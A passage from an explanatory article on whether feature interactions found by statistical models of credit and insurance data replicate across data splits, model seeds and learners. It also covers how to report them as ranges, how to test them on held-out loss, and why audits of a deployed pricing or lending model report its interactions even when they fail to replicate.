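A similarity of 0.21 means that two lists of five typically share one or two pairs. Two lists of five pairs drawn at random from the 253 would have an average similarity of about 0.01, so the lists aren't arbitrary. But they differ too much for any one of them to be presented as the interactions in credit data. Gao and Sun attribute the instability to the lack of strong interactions. The losses support this, since the kept pairs didn't improve HELOC predictions at all and improved the UCI predictions slightly in four of five splits.

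A less specific claim about the UCI data is more stable. The latest month's repayment status appeared in 16 of the 26 selections across the five splits. Its partner usually changed, and only its pairing with the latest bill amount appeared in every split. It is reasonable to report that repayment status interacts with another feature, most consistently the latest bill amount.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, as saying that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics performed equally well on the test sample. He also tried to capture interactions with small adjustments for overlapping groups of customers, but nothing beat the single overall scorecard.

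### Checking a finding on other models

The most useful check is to refit the same kind of model on separate rows. Changing only the random seed is a weaker check, because both models learn from the same noise. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) points out that disagreement between seeds is stronger evidence than agreement. If an interaction changes from one seed to the next, the procedure very likely can't recover it reliably, although the cause may just be too little data. If it stays the same, both runs may still be wrong, for example because the true interaction involves more features than the model's pairwise terms allow.

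A second kind of model helps detect systematic errors. Two boosted models can share a false pattern that comes from the way trees split, but a neural network probably wouldn't reproduce it. If the two kinds of model disagree about a pair, the pair may be an artefact, a proxy, or a true interaction that only one of them represents well. Gao and Sun expect that confirming boosted trees with a different learner would remove proxies along with some true interactions, but they haven't tested this. Agreement isn't conclusive either, since the random forest and nearest-neighbour model of college enrolment both gave high scores to the same probably spurious pairs.

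The results of these refits belong in the report as a range. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes methods that do this for single features, and *CASHomon Sets* (2026) builds Rashomon sets that span several model classes. For a pair, one could write that brand and bonus-malus interacted with an average strength of 8% of the spread of the predictions, that a second model reproduced between 8% and 100% of the pattern, and that four of five splits kept the pair. The reader also needs to know the number of models, which learners produced them and how much loss was acceptable. A range from lowest to highest never narrows as models are added, so the share of models that contain the interaction is worth reporting too.

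Held-out loss provides a different check because it compares the interaction with real outcomes instead of another model. Once an additive model's curves fit well, an analyst can add the pair and measure the change in loss on new rows. It's better to test pairs one at a time. On the full insurance data, keeping all 23 pairs that were strong in the first model gave a slightly lower deviance than keeping the 12 replicated ones, but that result doesn't validate each of the 23 pairs.

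This check needs a lot of data for weak interactions. With squared error, suppose the interaction has strength s and the noise has standard deviation σ. If s is much smaller than σ, adding the correct term reduces the loss by s² on average, but the reduction varies between rows with a standard deviation of about 2σs. For the average reduction to be two standard errors above zero, the test needs

n ≈ 16(σ/s)²

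rows. That is 1,600 rows if s is a tenth of σ, and 40,000 if it is a fiftieth. HELOC's held-out fifth has about 2,100 rows, so a failure to improve the loss there says little about very weak interactions.

### When only the deployed model matters

An auditor who asks whether a lender's model gives two groups different penalties for the same large loan needs to examine only that model. The same is true of someone explaining a refusal, looking for a fault, or checking that a tariff follows a rule. Applicants receive the deployed model's predictions, even if another model would have predicted equally well without the interaction. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* therefore considers it desirable for an audit to report even a model's accidental interactions.

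In this setting, an auditor should report interactions even if they fail to replicate. Suppose an insurer used Gao and Sun's first model to set prices. Its corrections for new cars in each region come largely from noise, but they would still change what owners pay. Their failure to replicate makes the finding more serious, because it suggests the price differences have no sound basis.

Other models matter again if the lender retrains regularly, because the next model may lack the interaction or have a new one. They also matter if the lender defends a harmful interaction as necessary for accuracy. One model with nearly the same held-out loss and no such interaction refutes that defence, even if such models are rare in the Rashomon set.
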